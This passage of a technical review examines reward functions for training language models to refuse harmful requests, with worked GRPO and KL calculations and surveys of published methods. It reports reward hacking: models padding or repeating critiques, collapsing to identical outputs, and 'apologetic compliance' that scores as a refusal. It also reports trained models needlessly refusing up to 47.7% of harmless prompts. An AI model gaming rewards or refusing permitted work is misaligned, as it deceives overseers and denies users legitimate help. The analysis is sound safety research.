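With the full method, a Llama model answered 99% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 79%, while its success rate at resisting harmful requests fell from 93% to 90%. But Δ contributed little. When the researchers left it out and intervened on every prompt, the model still answered 99% of the harmless prompts, and its score on XSTest's harmful prompts fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. These results show that the method as a whole works, but not that the refusal vector can recognize refusals.

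Δ would also be unsuitable for scoring finished answers, because it depends only on the prompt and the beginning of the answer. The reference refusal and the apologetic compliance both begin "I'm sorry", so they would get the same value.

Kadadekar's results suggest adding examples of what the answer should not be. Subtracting the similarity to an average unsafe answer improved the ranking for every encoder on all three collections. In a related test, 80 to 634 labelled unsafe answers from other prompts recovered most of the improvement. For refusals, the equivalent would be a set of compliant answers, which a developer could collect from a model without safety training.

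### The missing experiment

A direct test could apply the four-cell design from Frias's audit to about 200 requests, each with its own reference refusal. The refusals and compliant answers should match in length as well as word overlap, because length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Apologetic compliance, explained refusals and redirections should be in separate sets, because an average over all answers could hide a failure on any of them. Several people and models should write the texts, since Frias's rule failed on a second author's rewrites. Another set of unedited model answers, labelled by whether each one provides what the user asked for, would show how often the hard cases occur in practice.

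The test should include BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, common encoders such as MiniLM and all-mpnet-base-v2, and the BGE and mxbai encoders that did relatively well in Frias's audit. It should also include a large encoder such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the repaired encoders NegMPNet and HedgeMPNet. The baselines would be word overlap, answer length and a list of refusal phrases. Each scorer would run with all three kinds of reference.

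The main result would be how often the refusal scores higher than the compliant answer to the same request. With 200 requests, the standard error near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 60% would usually be distinguishable from chance. A linear classifier on the encoders' embeddings would test whether the embeddings contain information that cosine similarity misses. It should be trained on explicit refusals and tested on implicit refusals of new requests, so that it can't succeed just by recognizing the phrase "I can't".

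| Refusal wins at equal overlap | Refusal wins when the compliant answer shares more words | Linear classifier | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Well below 50% | Near chance | Evidence for missing polarity information |
| About 50% | Well below 50% | Well above chance | The information is there, but the cosine barely reflects it |
| Well above 50% | Well below 50% | Well above chance | The cosine reflects polarity, but wording outweighs it |
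| Well above 50% | Well above 50% | Well above chance | Evidence against blindness, even if the scores are close |

The first result would still leave some doubt, because Deng's more flexible classifiers found information about word order that a linear one missed. Given the negation studies, the third result is the one to expect from the better encoders. It would mean a similarity reward could work on ordinary answers and still favour a compliant answer that copies the wording of the reference refusal.

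## What happens when similarity is the training reward

Training algorithms compare the scores of several answers or weigh a higher score against a penalty, so the effect of a small gap in scores depends on the algorithm as well as the scorer.

### Small gaps in group-relative training

Most of the training runs described below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a reward function scores them. An answer with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

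Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The table works this out for two invented groups of answers to a request that the model should decline.

| Answer | Well-ordered group: reward | Advantage | Mis-ordered group: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
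| Refusal A | 0.91 | 1.34 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Refusal B | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.86 | −0.30 |
| Compliance A | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Compliance B | 0.88 | −1.34 | 0.80 | −1.49 |

All the rewards in the well-ordered group lie within 0.03 of each other, but dividing by σ removes the scale, so the advantages would be the same if the gaps were ten times wider. A model can therefore still learn to refuse from close scores. BERTScore's baseline rescaling would not change the advantages either, since it only subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another.

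In the mis-ordered group, training reinforces a compliant answer most and discourages a correct refusal. The two refusals still average an advantage of 0.20, compared with −0.20 for the compliant answers, because Compliance B scores so low. The refusal rate might therefore rise at first. But once answers like Compliance B become rare, the refusals are compared mainly with answers like Compliance A, which scores higher than both.

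Another problem arises when a group contains no refusals. If a model refuses a certain request 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain a refusal. In the other 92%, GRPO still ranks the compliant answers against each other. The answer most similar to the reference refusal gets the highest advantage, and it could easily be one that apologizes before complying. A reward that checked only whether an answer declined would give all eight the same score, and every advantage would be 0.

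GRPO also magnifies reward gaps that arise by chance, but these tend to cancel out over many groups, unlike an error that always raises the score of the same wording.

### A penalty on drift

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the same probability for the model in training. Training then tries to maximize

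E[r(x, y)] − b · E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

where both averages are over answers from π, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, which is 0 when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by rewriting the objective as b log Z(x) minus b times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the second part depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

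Suppose all refusals get the same score and all compliant answers score 0.02 lower. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(0.02/b), which is 1.22 at b = 0.1 and 7.4 at b = 0.01. A model that initially refused half the time would then refuse 55% of the time at b = 0.1 and 88% at b = 0.01. If compliant answers scored 0.02 higher instead, a model that initially refused 90% of the time would refuse 88% of the time at b = 0.1 and 55% at b = 0.01.

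The next table applies the formula to the two groups above, assuming that the starting model gives each of the four answers equally often.

| Penalty strength b | Refusals at the optimum, well-ordered group | Refusals at the optimum, mis-ordered group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 12% |

With a strong penalty, the mis-ordered scores do little harm because Compliance B's low score offsets Compliance A's high score. With a weak penalty, Compliance A makes up 88% of the answers. So a reward that looks harmless in a run with a strong penalty can still do serious damage when the penalty is weaker.

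GRPO often includes a drift penalty as well, but it divides the advantages by σ and not the penalty, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying b by σ. In the well-ordered group σ is 0.011, so a penalty of 0.1 would act on the raw scores like one of about 0.001. Small gaps therefore offer less protection under GRPO than you would expect from the table, although real runs usually stop well before the optimum.

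### Low variance and slow learning

Close scores do have a cost when the algorithm uses raw rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers sampled from the model. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

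(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

if other factors, such as answer length, stay the same. If every gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and this lower bound rises by a factor of about 4.6. The result holds however accurately the reward ranks the answers.

Their experiments show that a reward can rank answers perfectly and still train a model slowly. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several rewards, using a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for true quality. One reward ranked every pair of answers correctly, but they had squeezed its scores together, which gave it a variance of 0.111. The others had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly, yet true quality rose much faster with them.

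Accuracy still mattered. After one pass through the data, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, though these figures cover only a handful of rewards. In longer runs, quality levelled off sooner under the less accurate rewards and sometimes fell.

The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the others in its group but doesn't divide by σ. GRPO does divide by σ, which should avoid some of the slowdown caused purely by a small reward scale, but this can't help when the model almost never produces the answers that the reward would score differently. Razin and colleagues also note that the same reward can have high variance for one model and low variance for another, so a test on a fixed set of refusals and compliant answers can't fully predict how well a reward will train a given model.

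### Training runs with similarity rewards

None of the four projects below, which trained models with similarity rewards, counts polarity errors in its main results, though two of Plashchinsky's five tasks depend on polarity. GPT-2 Small had to name the opposite of an adjective, and GPT-2 Large had to turn a positive first-person sentence into a negative one. The reward was the cosine similarity with the parent model's output, with negative values set to 0 and an optional exponent to emphasize high similarities.

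Over 100,000 training episodes, the average reward for opposites rose to between 0.7 and 0.8. For sentiment, it quickly reached about 0.4 and stayed there, while the model's outputs lost nearly all their variety. Plashchinsky suggests that the model had found a family of negative rewrites that scored well.

These tasks could have directly tested whether a cosine reward teaches polarity, but the training curves show only the reward, the variety of the outputs and the size of the updates. Suppose the prompt word is "hot" and the parent's answer is "cold". Opposites often have similar vectors, so a model that repeated "hot" might earn a fairly high reward. To interpret the curves, readers would need to know how many outputs had the right polarity, or at least what reward the model would have earned by copying the prompt.

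Zhang and colleagues evaluated their Tibetan models more broadly. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples, then trained it with GRPO on about 90,000 more pairs of Tibetan and Chinese sentences, sampling eight translations per prompt. If s is the cosine with the reference translation, the similarity reward was

R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) otherwise

where the threshold τ matched the quality that the model had reached after fine-tuning. The threshold stops training from ranking poor translations by small differences in similarity. It doesn't change the order of translations above it, so it couldn't correct a reversed translation that scored higher than a faithful one.

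The similarity reward raised the model's average similarity to the references from 0.559 to 0.716, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap in words and phrases, from 0.395 to 0.452. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data reached 0.828 and 0.601. A language model judge preferred the fine-tuned model's translations in 59% of comparisons and the similarity-trained model's in 34%. But the fine-tuned model did worse on Chinese reading comprehension, averaging 41.8 against 47.0. For Tibetan headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, the judge preferred the similarity-trained model by 51% to 35%.

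These results show that training with cosine similarity can improve translations overall, although they don't measure how often the model dropped or added a negation. The researchers checked that their encoder's scores matched the degree of equivalence in a small set of sentence pairs, but an encoder can pass such a check and still give high scores to pairs with opposite meanings.

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* combines BERTScore with three other rewards, which score the output's format, how well the model's description matches the video, and how much the model's notes help to predict the reference line. The method scales each reward separately within the group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before adding them up, so BERTScore's narrow range doesn't reduce its influence.

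The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.1 out of 100 on three qualities judged by a language model, compared with 69.2 for the starting model and 69.8 after fine-tuning alone. Raising BERTScore's weight from 1.0 to 1.2, while keeping the other three weights at 1.0, lowered the score for visual grounding from 74.1 to 71.4 and for fit with the character and situation from 70.5 to 67.3. The paper attributes this drop to surface-level matching, which is plausible, but the main results come from a single training run. The paper also didn't test a version without BERTScore, so BERTScore's contribution is unclear.

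Polarity could easily matter in this task. If the script has a character answer "I won't go with you", the line "I'll go with you" would probably keep most of the BERTScore reward. Judges scored visual grounding, fit with the character and naturalness. A judge might mark down a character who agreed when the script had them refuse, but the scores don't separate that error from others.

Li and colleagues' comparison of rewards is the most informative about BERTScore because they trained a separate model with each reward. They used GRPO with about 29,500 open-ended prompts and groups of four answers. They tested BERTScore; ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap; a 3-billion-parameter reward model; and PrefBERT, a much smaller model that reads the answer and the reference together and predicts a human quality rating. GPT-4 and human annotators rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

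| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rating | 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rating | 3-billion-parameter model, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

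Training on BERTScore hardly changed the larger model's human rating and made the smaller model's GPT-4 rating much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal from ROUGE-L and BERTScore was too weak, because these rewards changed little during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO rescales small differences and a weak signal would not easily lower a model's rating from 3.21 to 2.47.

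The references may be partly responsible for the lower ratings. Many came from Reddit, and fine-tuning the smaller model directly on them lowered its rating to 2.57, nearly as far as the BERTScore reward did. BERTScore may have worked as designed and moved the answers towards mediocre references. Writing good reference refusals would avoid that problem, but not polarity blindness. GPT-4 and the annotators considered factual accuracy, so an answer that reversed the facts should have lost marks, but the ratings also reflect clarity, conciseness and other qualities, so a low rating doesn't show that the facts were reversed.

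### How models have exploited similarity rewards

A model exploits a reward when its score rises without the improvement the reward was meant to measure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two clear cases in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained models to compare and critique two responses, and rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. A language model, not an encoder, measured the resemblance by extracting the points in each critique and matching them.

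Wang and colleagues first rewarded the model for recall, the share of the human critic's points that it also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques, because an extra point can raise recall but never lower it. Its reward rose while its results on benchmarks got worse. They switched to F1, which also penalizes points that the human critic didn't make. In long runs the model then repeated identical critiques and its answers became extremely long. The similarity reward rose again while the model got worse at choosing the better response. They then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

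BERTScore recall has a similar weakness, because adding text to an answer can't lower recall if contextual effects are small. An answer could repeat the reference refusal, add the forbidden steps, and keep full recall, though F1 would penalize the extra text.

The Tibetan experiments show a model exploiting a gap in an encoder. Without a rule that checked the script, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, which a multilingual encoder does not penalize. In Zhang and colleagues' runs that combined BLEU and cosine rewards, average similarity to the references was 0.618 with the rule and 0.231 without it. The lower figure suggests that the encoder scored the mixed outputs poorly too, so the problem was partly unstable training and not only high scores for bad text.

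A similarity reward can also make all of a model's answers to a prompt the same. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write social media posts about news articles. To score a new post, they multiplied its cosine similarity to each past post by a weight for that past post's success, then used the highest result as the reward. The outputs varied for about 80 steps and became more alike over the next 20. After that, all eight answers to a prompt were identical and contained little more than the article's title and a link. Identical answers get the same reward, so every advantage was 0 and training could not restore variety.

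GRPO can magnify small differences in reward, as two batches from this run show. In an early batch, rewards ranged from 0.21 to 0.48, and by the GRPO formula the best answer's advantage was about 1.6. In a later batch, rewards ranged only from 0.35 to 0.38, but the best answers still had an advantage of about 1.5. The average reward was about 0.36 in both batches, so the answers had become more alike without scoring better. Krishnan and Evans had also added penalties for faults such as repetition, and they partly blame these for making bland answers the safest choice, so the collapse cannot be clearly attributed to the similarity reward alone.

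No model in these cases learned to reverse the polarity of its answers. To show that a model exploits polarity blindness, a researcher would need to label the polarity of its answers independently of the reward and find that the reward rose while the share of answers with the right polarity fell. A comparison run with a reward that detects polarity would help rule out a general decline in quality.

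The closest evidence comes from scoring edited texts. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether scoring methods would be safe to optimize, but did not train models with them. In one test, they reversed a review's overall verdict while keeping its structure and vocabulary. The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations, on a set of peer-grading reviews. For a good scorer, the change should be clearly negative.

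| Scorer | Change after reversing the verdict |
|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | +0.28 |
| BERTScore | −0.06 |
| Four language model judges | −0.26 to −1.09 |

The change in BERTScore had a margin of error of 0.19, so the metric didn't reliably penalize the reversed reviews. Its failure on this set went beyond polarity, since it also failed to penalize reviews that had lost every other sentence (+0.05, with the same margin) and its correlation with human ratings was slightly negative. The result shows that a model could reverse its verdict in such a setting with almost no loss in BERTScore, but not that training would lead it to do so, since training doesn't favor a change that leaves the reward the same.

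### What this implies for refusals

The case against using a similarity reward to train refusals depends on several premises:

- The reward for answering a harmful request is the answer's similarity to a reference refusal.
- The model sometimes writes compliant answers that repeat much of the refusal's wording.
- The scorer gives those answers higher scores than it gives most of the model's own refusals.
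- No other part of the reward lowers the scores of compliant answers enough to correct the order.
- Training continues long enough, and with a weak enough drift penalty, for the difference to change the model's behaviour.

If all of these hold, training should replace some refusals with this kind of compliance. The developer controls the choice of reward, the other reward terms and the length of training. The claim about scores is the least certain. Hard triplets and Frias's unmatched comparisons make it plausible for compliant answers that copy the reference, but no study has tested it on answers that models give.

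The reward may still teach the model to refuse in most comparisons, because an ordinary compliant answer differs from a refusal in much more than polarity and may score far below it. The dangerous answers, which apologize but comply, might be too rare to matter, but this depends on b. Suppose the starting model writes one such answer for every 1,000 refusals, and the scorer gives it 0.05 more than the refusals. By the formula for the optimal policy, the number would rise to only 1.6 per 1,000 refusals at b = 0.1, but to 148 at b = 0.01.

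This reply is therefore convincing for short, cautious training but much weaker for long runs with little penalty. It also assumes that the model already refuses fairly often. If the model nearly always complies, most groups early in training would contain no refusals, and in those groups the reward favours compliant answers that sound like refusals.

Another reply is that an exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible score, so no compliant answer can beat it. Suppose the mis-ordered group also includes a near-copy of the reference refusal that scores 0.99 and that the starting model writes only 1% of the time. At b = 0.01, refusals would then make up 94% of the answers at the optimum, up from 12%. Strong optimization can therefore correct for the wrong order if the model finds the reference wording.

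This reply is somewhat convincing when every prompt has the same reference, because a model can learn a single stock refusal word for word. It is less convincing when each prompt has its own reference, because the model isn't given the text it should match and may rarely come close. Even where copying works, the model would learn one wording, and training would discourage a good refusal in different words whenever its score fell below the group's average.

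Developers can also add a reward that directly checks whether the answer declines. The table shows how a perfect check, which gives 1 to refusals and 0 to compliant answers, affects the mis-ordered group under two ways of combining it with the similarity reward. One scales the two rewards separately before adding them, as the role-play system does. The other adds the raw rewards and then applies the GRPO formula.

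| Answer | Advantage with similarity only | Advantage with separate scaling | Advantage with raw rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1.04 |
| Refusal B | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Compliance A | 1.09 | 0.09 | −0.87 |
| Compliance B | −1.49 | −2.49 | −1.12 |

Both versions rank the refusals first, but with separate scaling Compliance A still has a slightly positive advantage, and the check would need a weight above 1.09 to make it negative. Adding the raw rewards works better here because the check differs by 1 between refusals and compliant answers, while the similarity scores differ by at most 0.13. Similarity works best for ranking refusals against each other, and it alone determines the ranking when every answer in a group is a refusal, because the check then gives them all the same score.

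The check must correctly classify the answers that similarity misjudges. If it relied on stock phrases and mistook Compliance A for a refusal, adding the raw rewards would again give Compliance A the highest advantage, at 0.64, ahead of the refusals at 0.60 and 0.49.

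## Which rewards are used to train refusals, and how they fail

None of the five refusal-training methods described below, from 2024 to 2026, rewards an answer for its embedding similarity to a reference refusal. Their rewards come from graded propositions, a list of refusal phrases, moderation scores, a guard model (a classifier trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe) and a language model that grades answers against written guidance. Five methods are too few to show that nobody trains refusals with a similarity reward, but they suggest that polarity blindness is more of a risk for developers considering such a reward than a known fault in current practice.

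*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an exception. It defines one of its safety objectives as the similarity between the harmful purpose that a model identifies in its reasoning and the true purpose of the request, but it computes the actual reward by having GPT-4o grade the reasoning against written guidance. The comparison also concerns what the user wants, so it doesn't measure whether the answer declines.

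### Grading one proposition at a time

OpenAI described an early method of this kind. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the idea of a good answer into 21 propositions, for example that the answer contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, or includes disallowed content. A language model reads the request and the answer and gives the probability that each proposition is true. The reward for answer c to prompt p is

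R(p, c) = H(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where H is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The φᵢ are the probabilities, plus a few combined scores for how acceptable the answer is overall. The researchers fitted the weights wᵢ with the same kind of loss as MATCHA's, which asks the better answer to lead by at least 1. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief, apologetic refusal should beat a judgmental one, and both should beat an answer with disallowed content.

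This reward accounts for polarity because the grader judges separately whether the answer states a refusal and whether it gives the forbidden content. The answer that apologizes but complies would still rank last if the grader recognized its steps as disallowed.

Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the grader. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, average accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest of four graders to 93.6% for the largest, a model comparable in size to GPT-4. For the proposition about inability to comply, the four graders scored 5.6%, 94.4%, 29.1% and 98.3%, from smallest to largest. The first two figures add up to 100%, as they would if one grader always answered yes and the other always answered no. If so, the second grader scored 94.4% without distinguishing between answers, and the largest grader did only 3.9 points better.

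The combined ranking was more reliable. With the largest grader, a worse answer outscored the ideal refusal in only 0.28% of comparisons. These answers came from a model instructed to include specific faults, so natural answers may be harder to rank.

In human evaluations, 97.3% of the trained model's answers contained nothing unsafe, and it avoided needless refusals on 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human comparisons scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. An earlier version of that second model refused every harmless prompt in the test because too few of the human comparisons ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. Its reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. So a trained reward model can also fail to separate refusal from compliance, for reasons unrelated to embedding similarity.

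### Matching refusal phrases

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler check. An answer counts as a refusal if it begins with or contains one of 20 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I apologize", "I cannot", "I can't" and "As an AI". Apart from a reward for correct formatting, an answer to a harmful request earns a fixed amount if it counts as a refusal and nothing if it doesn't. An answer to a harmless request loses the same amount if it counts as a refusal. If it doesn't, it can earn a helpfulness reward, but only if it is better than its group's average.

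Applied to the filing-cabinet answers, the phrase list gives these results:

| Answer | Declines the request | V |
|---|---|---|
| Reference refusal | Yes | 1 |
| Look-alike compliance | No | 0 |
| Reworded refusal | Yes | 0 |
| Apologetic compliance | No | 1 |

The check gets both difficult cases wrong. It gives full marks to a model that apologises and then explains the steps, and no marks to one that declines in new words. It can also penalise good replies to harmless requests. A good reply to someone who wants help apologising to a neighbour will probably contain "I'm sorry", so the check would mistake it for a refusal and lower its reward.

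AlphaAlign's prompt makes these errors less likely by telling the model to reason about safety first and to refuse with one fixed sentence. A model that follows this instruction won't reword its refusals. But the reward still doesn't penalise harmful steps that follow a matching phrase. Zhang and colleagues list the string-matching check as a limitation and don't report its accuracy.

After training, the success rate of an automated attack called PAIR on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 67.7% to 4.6%. The researchers measured success with the same phrase check, followed by a guard model. If matching a phrase was enough for an answer to count as safe, the test would have missed answers that apologized but still complied, just as the reward did.

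Results from another group avoid this overlap. Sun and colleagues trained three reasoning models with AlphaAlign for comparison and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. On direct harmful requests, 87% to 93% of the answers were safe, compared with at least 99% for models trained with their own method. Phrase matching may explain part of the difference, but the methods differ in many other ways.

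### Scoring harm instead of refusal

A developer can also reward the absence of harm and leave the form of the answer open. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, use separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, a moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. If m is the highest of these scores, the reward is

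r = 1 if m < 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise

For harmless prompts, a general preference model scores how well the answer completes the task.

The safety reward doesn't depend on polarity. The reworded refusal gets the full reward because it contains nothing harmful, but so does a blank answer, or one that responds to a question about Molotov cocktails by saying that cocktails are sweet, an example from Kim and colleagues. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly stopped rising, the answers became much shorter and the model started refusing harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts, which had their own reward, gave a better balance.

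If a response apologizes and then complies anyway, a moderation score lowers its reward only when the steps it gives fall into one of the harm categories. Instructions for opening a cabinet involve no hate, violence or sex, so they might pass even if the developer's policy forbids them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, use a guard model called Qwen3Guard, which labels both the safety of an answer and whether it complies. Their "sensitive" prompts are harmless requests that look risky. Before penalties for errors such as bad formatting, the rewards are:

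| Prompt | Answer | Safety reward | Compliance reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1.5 | None | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 0 | None | 0 |
| Sensitive | Safe, complies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Sensitive | Safe, refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sensitive | Unsafe, complies | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Polarity counts only for sensitive prompts. The last two rows show a weakness of adding rewards together. Under the published formula, an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt gets twice the reward of a safe refusal. Unsafe answers to harmless requests may be rare, but the formula doesn't discourage a model from choosing one over a refusal.

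The trained 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 99.0% of harmful prompts, up from 68.9%, and refused 4.3% of harmless ones, down from 5.1%. Qwen3Guard also judged these tests, so if it misclassified some kinds of harmful answers as safe, both the reward and the reported safety rate would be too high. The paper's main text gives no error rate for the guard.

Other evidence shows that guard models make errors. Sun and colleagues found that Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 89.3% of a model's answers before safety training and 99.0% after it. People had labelled all of the answers in the second set safe, so the 99.0% shows that the guard rarely flags safe answers, but not whether it catches harmful ones.

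Mu and colleagues applied three automated checks to answers to 790 unsafe prompts. For a model trained only to be helpful, the checks rated 69.3%, 73.7% and 85.7% of the answers safe. For the model trained with the researchers' rules, all three rated about 95% or 96% safe. Checks that agree on a finished model may therefore still disagree early in training, when the reward has to grade many more harmful answers.

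### A judge with written guidance

SAVeR² trains models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each harmful prompt, one language model prepares guidance on what good safety reasoning should cover, which harmful details an answer might reveal and what safe advice would be useful. GPT-4o then uses this guidance to grade the trained model's reasoning and answer. The total reward is the sum of four scores between 0 and 1, with equal weights:

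- safety of the reasoning, including whether it identifies the risk
- absence of harmful content
- consistency between the reasoning and the answer
- usefulness of any safe advice

Two of the grading prompts take polarity into account. The harmful-content prompt requires an explicit refusal of unsafe requests and gives 0 to an answer that assists with them. The consistency prompt checks that the answer carries out a decision to refuse. Consistency isn't enough by itself, since a model that wrongly judges a request safe and then answers it fully can still score well for consistency. When Sun and colleagues removed the harmful-content score, the share of safe answers on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 98.4% to 66.4%.

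GPT-4o's grades agreed with human judgments in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the score. The written guidance reduced its average error from 0.158 to 0.101, and that of a much smaller grader, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.279 to 0.201. Training with the smaller grader still worked almost as well, producing models that gave safe answers 97.5% of the time, compared with 98.7% when GPT-4o was the grader. The smaller grader's errors may have mostly cancelled out, but errors that consistently favour one kind of wording would not.

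The method's clearest failure was needless refusal. The original model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless prompts across three tests, and training on the four scores raised this to 47.7%. Adding rewards for answering harmless prompts lowered it to 22.3%, but also reduced safe answers from 99.0% to 96.1%. A reward that detects refusals accurately can therefore still produce a model that refuses far too often if training includes too few cases where refusing is wrong.

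### The difficult answers under each reward

The next table lists predictions of how each reward would score four kinds of answer, assuming the developer's policy forbids explaining how to open the cabinet. The predictions follow from the rewards' published definitions, and nobody has tested them.

| Reward | Short stock refusal | Refusal that explains itself | Apologetic compliance | Redirection to a locksmith |
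|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded propositions | High | Lower, for extra content | Low if the grader recognizes the steps as disallowed | Lower, for stating no refusal |
| Phrase list | High | Low unless it contains a listed phrase | High | Low |
| Moderation score | High | High | Low if the steps fit a harm category | High |
| Guard model | High | High | Low if the guard labels the steps unsafe | High |
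| Judge with guidance | Medium, for offering no safe advice | High if it also offers safe advice | Low if the judge recognizes the harm | Unclear |

Only the phrase list rewards the apologetic compliance by design. The other methods would reward it only if they misclassified the content or had no category for it. The last entry is unclear because the SAVeR² grading prompt accepts an answer that redirects the user appropriately but also requires an explicit refusal of any unsafe request.

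The methods also differ in which refusals they reward. Mu and colleagues mark down anything beyond a brief refusal, while SAVeR² rewards safe alternatives. A developer using a similarity reward also chooses between these styles when writing the reference answer, perhaps without noticing.

### Negation in the judge's instructions

Replacing an embedding with a language-model judge may bring back the problem with negation, this time in the question put to the judge. The evidence comes from images. In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could check pictures against requirements such as "a non-wooden bench". For each requirement they asked two questions, such as whether the bench is wooden, where the right answer is no, and whether it is non-wooden, where the right answer is yes.

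The researchers compared the judges' verdicts on 600 images with the majority view of three people, using Cohen's kappa, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All six instruction-tuned judges did worse with the negated questions.

| Judge | Kappa, positive questions | Kappa, negated questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 66.5 | −7.8 |
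| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.8 | 44.3 | −8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.7 | 54.1 | −15.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.5 | 52.6 | −16.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.7 | 41.8 | −17.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.0 | 50.2 | −18.8 |

Larger judges did not reliably lose less, since the largest lost more than twice as much as Qwen3-VL-32B. Judges were also much less accurate when asked about the whole description at once than when asked about each element. For Qwen3-VL-32B, kappa fell from 74.3 to 48.2. Mu and colleagues likewise found that language models judge single propositions more accurately than a whole policy.

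Judges of text refusals may have the same weakness, but this is only a hypothesis. An image judge has to find an object, recognize its properties and relate them to the question, and negation might interfere with any of these steps. A text judge has no image to interpret, and the judges used for refusals are often different models, such as GPT-4o. In text experiments by Kim, Koo and Lim, models often mishandled negated questions even when they had learned the relevant facts. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but the experiments did not test the grading of refusals.

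Some grading prompts contain negated criteria. In SAVeR², the prompt for harmless requests awards points if the "output contains no harmful content" and sets the whole score to 0 if the answer fails that criterion. The paper doesn't report human agreement separately for this prompt. Mu and colleagues avoid negation in one criterion by asking whether a refusal contains additional content. Their scoring rule then requires the answer "false". Other developers could do the same, or ask their judge both forms of the question and check whether the verdicts match.

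### Adding a similarity score or putting it behind a gate

A developer may still want similarity in the reward, for example to teach a house style for refusals. The developer can add similarity to a score for whether the answer declines, or use a gate, which first checks that the answer declines and then uses similarity only to rank the answers that pass.

Let d be a judge's probability that an answer declines the request, and s its similarity to the reference refusal, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The sum is d + s. The gated reward is

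r = 1 + s if d ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The added 1 keeps every refusal's reward well above that of any compliant answer, even when the refusal's similarity is low. The next table uses the GRPO formula to calculate the advantages for an invented group of four answers.

| Answer | d | s | Sum | Advantage, sum | Gated reward | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the reference | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.90 | 1.38 |
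| Reworded refusal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.56 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| Look-alike compliance | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −1.11 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Apologetic compliance | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.95 |

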